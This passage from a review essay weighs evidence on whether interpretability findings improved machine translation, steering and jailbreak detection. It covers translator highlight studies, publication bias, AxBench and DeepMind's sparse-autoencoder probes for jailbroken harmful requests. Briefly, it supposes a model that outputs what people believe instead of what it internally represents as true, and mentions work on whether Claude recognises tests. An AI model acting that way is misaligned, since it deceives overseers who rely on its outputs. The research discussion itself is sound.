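Italian translators who saw the uncertainty highlights changed 25% of the highlighted text. To check whether the highlighting itself had led to some of these edits, the researchers looked at what translators without highlights had done to the same text. Those translators changed only 11% of it, compared with 6% of randomly chosen text. So the highlights tended to fall on real problems, but they also prompted edits that translators would not otherwise have made. In Dutch, translators changed 20% of the highlighted text when they saw the highlights and 22% when they didn't, which gives no sign of such prompting.

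### Quality and critical errors

Judges' overall quality scores hardly differed between conditions, because post-editing brought most segments close to the maximum score. Error counts differed more, but the pattern was inconsistent between languages. In Italian, translations edited with human-marked highlights had by far the fewest errors, and those edited with uncertainty highlights had the most. In Dutch, translations edited with uncertainty highlights had the fewest errors, and those edited with human-marked highlights had more than those edited without highlights.

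The planted errors gave the clearest result in favour of highlights. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights and 60% to 63% with them. Sarti describes this in his dissertation as a 15–20% reduction in critical errors, but those are percentage points. The share of planted errors left in the text fell from 56% to about 37–40%, a relative reduction of roughly 30%.

This result is based on only 13 errors and six translators per condition. Three of the errors were wrong acronyms in a single document, and no translator working without highlights corrected any of them. Without that document, the advantage of highlights falls from 16–19 percentage points to about 8–13.

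Planted errors also favour the uncertainty method. NLLB didn't generate these words, so it is likely to give them low probability, and its uncertainty flagged all 13 in both languages. The model's own mistakes are words it rated as more probable than the alternatives, so they should be harder to catch this way. Even with every planted error highlighted, translators left 40% uncorrected.

Missing highlights may also do harm. The trained detector failed to mark one of the planted additions in either language. Three of the six translators who worked with that detector's highlights corrected the addition, compared with all six who worked without highlights. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Sarti and colleagues' concern that editors may overlook errors if they trust the highlights to be complete.

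### What the translators thought

Most translators rated the highlights as fairly accurate but not useful. They did not think the highlights had made them faster, improved their work or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one of the six people with human-marked highlights said the highlights made editing faster and easier.

The planted errors suggest that translators underestimated the benefit of the highlights, much as some had underestimated the benefit of post-editing in *DivEMT*. Their complaint about effort is better supported, because editing took longer when a larger share of the text was highlighted. For an agency, catching more critical errors may well be worth the extra effort in a medical abstract, but probably not in a Reddit comment.

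### Why human-marked errors did no better

Sarti and colleagues included the human-marked highlights to find out how much a better detector could help. These highlights matched translators' edits more closely than the automatic ones did, but they didn't consistently improve speed or quality, and translators corrected only slightly more planted errors with them. This undermines the usual assumption that highlights will become useful once detectors are accurate enough.

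A likely reason is that translators are responsible for the whole text, so they have to read every sentence, highlighted or not. Several said they ignored the highlights and checked each sentence because the highlights had missed errors. Highlighting then doesn't reduce how much they read, and they still have to work out what is wrong and how to fix it.

The human-marked highlights missed about a third of the planted errors, though, so they were an imperfect upper limit. Groups of three are also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The Italian error counts may reflect one, but the Dutch counts went in the opposite direction.

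The tie between the trained detector and the model's uncertainty is encouraging for developers because the uncertainty method needs no annotated errors for training. The method could be useful in languages without a good detector, if the developer can run the translation model with dropout. The tie is weaker evidence for interpretability, because Monte Carlo dropout is one of the comparison methods and QE4PE did not show translators attention-based highlights.

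### Sentence scores and suggested corrections

In *IntelliCAT*, Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2021) gave translators sentence scores, word highlights and suggested replacements, and reported that they worked 52.9% faster than when translating from scratch. That figure doesn't show how much these features contributed, because ordinary post-editing is also faster than translating from scratch. In *DivEMT*, translators given only Google's output worked 32% to 119% faster.

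Scores for whole sentences have been more successful at speeding up editing. Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, found that these scores significantly reduced the time student translators needed to edit English-Chinese translations. A sentence score may help a translator decide how carefully to read a sentence, which a highlight on one word can't do. Professionals might be less willing than students to skim a sentence because of its score.

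In *Smarter edits?*, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested highlights of likely errors and suggested corrections with professional English-Dutch translators. They used automatic post-editing, in which a language model corrects the translation, to find the words to highlight and propose replacements. Neither the highlights nor the suggestions improved speed or quality compared with ordinary post-editing. However, the translators preferred these highlights to those from a quality estimator, and the suggestions improved their overall experience.

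## How far the translation record generalises

How much we can learn from these studies about interpretability in general depends on how closely translation resembles other tasks and how many failed attempts were never published.

### How translation differs from other tasks

In some ways, interpretability has an unusually good chance of improving outcomes in translation. Researchers can look inside the model for something definite, such as how much of the source sentence the decoder used, and check what they find against thousands of errors that professional translators have already labelled. They can also test changes quickly. A researcher who has altered a few attention heads can translate a thousand test sentences and have a COMET score the same day.

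The same advantages help the competing methods. Human ratings can train a detector as well as test one, and Saunders and Byrne could write their sentences for correcting gender because they knew the right output. An internal method in translation therefore has to beat tools refined over years. In a task without ratings or known right answers, the same method might face no serious competition.

Results may not carry over even from one language pair to another. Three detectors that beat log-probability in German-English scored below it in HalOmi's average over 18 translation directions. Switching to a different task could easily affect results as much as switching languages.

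### Why published papers don't give a success rate

The obvious way to judge the field would be to count the papers in which an internal method won and divide by the total. The result would probably be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures. Suppose 100 teams try to improve a model with an interpretability finding and 10 succeed. If all 10 publish, along with one in nine of the other 90, readers see 20 papers, half of them successes. In general, if $r$ is the true success rate and a failure is $q$ times as likely as a success to reach print, the published rate is

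$$r' = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,q}$$

Nobody knows $q$ for interpretability, so nobody can work back from the published rate to the true one.

Some failures are published, though often informally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released their largely negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025 as a list of "snippets" that they didn't consider a good fit for a paper. Studies that compare many methods should suffer less from publication bias, because they are worth publishing whichever method wins. Guerreiro and colleagues' test of hallucination detectors compares many methods, as do Sarti and colleagues' test of word-level signals and HalOmi. A comparison method came first at the main task in all three, except in HalOmi's test of omissions, where the reversed ALTI+ led.

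Weak baselines also inflate the published rate. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a team that had tested sparse autoencoders as classifiers recalls being "initially tricked by promising results". Each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline, the improvement disappeared. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, and a less persistent team could have published the improvement in good faith. Comparing the best of several variants with a single baseline, as Attanasio and colleagues did in their gender experiment, has a similar effect.

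### How translation papers reported gains

Translation research as a whole had problems comparing systems. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2010 to 2020, each of which compared the quality of at least two translation systems.

| Practice | Period | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
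| Reported BLEU | 2010–2020 | 98.8% |
| Used BLEU alone, with no other metric or human evaluation | 2010–2020 | 74.3% |
| Used BLEU alone | 2019–2020 | 82.1% |
| Compared their scores with ones copied from other papers | 2019–2020 | nearly 40% |
| Compared systems that used different data | 2019–2020 | 38.5% |
| Combined BLEU alone, copied scores and different data, with no significance test or standard scoring tool | 2019–2020 | 17.4% |

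Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade, but 89% of them never appeared in these papers outside the ones that introduced them. The share of papers using significance tests peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

Marie and colleagues also showed how misleading a copied score can be. When they changed only how one system's Chinese-English output was split into words and how its punctuation was standardised before scoring, BLEU rose from 36.6 to 39.5. They also trained two English-German systems that differed only in the maximum length of their training sentences. Lowering the limit from 120 tokens to 60 cut BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6. Papers rarely mention this filtering, yet its effect was several times the 0.6-point gain that Dalvi and colleagues got by teaching a decoder morphology.

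Most of the interpretability studies from those years avoided the worst of these problems because they compared a model with an altered copy trained on the same data. But they also relied on small differences in BLEU. Encouragingly, Marie and colleagues noticed that papers tended to use stronger baseline systems at the end of the decade than at the beginning.

### Who gets the credit for an improvement

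Even a real improvement might have been made without the finding that inspired it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging interpretability by the decisions it enables, and counts only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. This is the right standard, but it is hard to apply because nobody can rerun a project without the finding. For example, the similar design by Kasai and colleagues suggests that Xu and colleagues might have moved decoder layers to the encoder even without their probe.

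A control experiment can settle part of the question. In the study that fine-tuned only the crucial attention heads, training random components of the same total size helped less, so the search for the heads accounts for the difference. Few of the other translation studies included such a control.

A count of interpretability papers can also miss gains that interpretability research contributed to. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, the discovery of induction heads, which let a Transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the text, directly influenced the design of Mamba, a rival architecture. Any resulting gain would be reported in papers about Mamba.

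### Use of interpretability findings elsewhere

Mosbach and colleagues looked for this wider influence in citations. They built a graph of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-technology conferences. They then read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that had been automatically labelled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of these papers proposed new methods. But of the 50 most cited papers outside the field, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

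The first figure is weaker evidence for looking inside models than it seems, because the field as they define it includes studies of behaviour. One of their examples of influence is that new methods for reducing bias cite datasets of stereotypes. Someone can build such a dataset and test a model on it without examining the model's internals.

In their survey, 133 of 138 respondents considered the field important. The most common reason, chosen by 90%, was that it helps people understand what models can and cannot do. Only 50% chose improving what models can do. Most respondents thought it very important for work on bias (72%) and reasoning (63%), but 52% thought it "somewhat important" for multilingual work. These are mainly researchers' views. About 41% of respondents were PhD students, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. One respondent objected that the questions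 were about whether interpretability helps at all, not whether it is the best use of limited time and money.

More recent work aims directly at changing models. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier surveys treated the field as an "observational science". They arranged over 200 papers by how researchers find a component, how they intervene on it and what they hope to improve. Most of the translation work on language models fits this scheme. The survey tags each paper by its methods for locating and steering, so it is a good guide to what people have tried. It can't provide a success rate because it doesn't tag whether each method beat a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning.

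### Steering against prompting in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison on a large scale. They had two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, respond to ordinary instructions while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

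$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent response that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero for fluency, instruction-following or concept inclusion makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by filling the text with the concept if it fails on either of the other two.

A second test used AUC to measure how well each method detected a concept in a passage. The table gives averages over the two models.

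| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks a language model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | trains a small number of added parameters | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for both jobs from examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
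| Sparse autoencoder | uses the feature labelled with the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Word counts | ignores the model's internals | – | 0.914 |

As in translation, internal signals were better at detecting something than at changing the output. Difference in means slightly outperformed prompting at detection, though counting words came close to both. Prompting was clearly better at steering, and its lead was larger on the larger model, where its score rose from about 0.71 to about 1.07 while ReFT-r1's fell slightly. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where steering beat a written instruction by the widest margin on the smallest Gemma model. Steering may become less effective relative to prompting as models get better at following instructions, although two model sizes are limited evidence.

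Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders scored poorly partly because of their labels, which another language model had generated. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested how much scores would improve with better labels. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features scored close to AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting.

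However, that LoRA score was for AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest were simpler for the model to understand, so some of the autoencoders' improvement may be due to easier concepts. They don't recommend feature steering for products, describing it as "controlled damage" to the model. They see its value in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

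AxBench doesn't contradict the better results that Scalena and colleagues got with autoencoders on literary style. Unlike a translator's style, every concept in AxBench came with a description in words, which prompting requires.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues chose a task where they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. Some of the harmless test prompts looked harmful, such as ones that quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to repeat it in capital letters.

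An ordinary linear probe can use every entry of the model's internal vector, so it can fit accidental patterns in the training data. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to do so, and would therefore do better on new kinds of prompt.

Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it matched the probe on familiar prompts but did worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the vectors also did worse on new prompts, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

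The autoencoders did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences, which may have improved the linear probe too, by stopping it from learning them. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time. After these results and similar ones from other groups, they gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

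Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the report, argues that the winning method's result isn't a success for interpretability, even though the method also reads the model's internal vectors. In his view, a probe used only as a classifier is a baseline, because nobody needs to understand the direction it has learned. By the same reasoning, sequence log-probability is a baseline in translation.

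### Understanding as a goal

Marks also thought that the task was a poor test. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that work better on new data, and that researchers had shown "bad judgement" about which applications gave interpretability a realistic chance of being useful. He expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases where people cannot collect data that separates what they want from what they don't. For example, a model might output what people believe to be true instead of what it represents internally as true. If the two always agree in the available data, more training on that data won't separate them, but examining the model's internals might.

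If he is right, translation is a poor place to look for that value, because the data needed to tell models apart is usually easy to get. For example, a researcher can distinguish a model that uses the pronoun from one that follows stereotypes by writing "The mechanic finished her work". If interpretability methods failed to beat fine-tuning on such sentences, that would be weak evidence about cases where nobody can write the distinguishing examples.

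However, Marks's own best example has become less convincing. He and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to remove gender from a classifier that identified people's professions from their biographies, without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but not that it refutes the general argument. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

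The DeepMind team replied that it had changed direction because of more than one experiment. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, and the team argued that finding uses for autoencoders should not be so hard if they were as good as people had hoped. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how it has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it can test on objective tasks connected to safety.

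Others reject practical gain as the measure. Several of Mosbach and colleagues' respondents valued interpretability as science in its own right, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." David Bau, in an essay discussed in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, defends curiosity-driven work because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. The translation record can't refute this, since a finding from 2025 may become useful in 2035. But while the argument justifies doing the research, it doesn't show that any particular finding has already helped someone. It also applies less well to studies whose stated aim was to improve translations.

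### Small open models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and often far fewer. Much of the work on language models uses Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B or Gemma-3-12B. Most interpretability methods require access to a model's parameters and internal activity, which the companies behind the strongest systems do not give to outside researchers. For example, researchers outside Google cannot switch off an attention head in Gemini to see how its Italian pronouns change.

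The companies can run such experiments themselves. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* mentions that Anthropic analysed internal activity during a safety audit of Claude, and Nanda notes that simple steering worked better than complex methods in Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises tests. None of the translation studies above had access to the internals of a leading closed model.

It is unclear whether stronger models would make interpretability more or less useful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that they would make it more useful, because problems such as hallucination and bias persist or even get worse as models grow. In translation, however, hallucinations have become rare in widely spoken languages as models have improved, so internal detectors have fewer to catch. Gender bias fits the argument better, since even TowerPlus, which used pronouns best, kept its strong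 masculine default.
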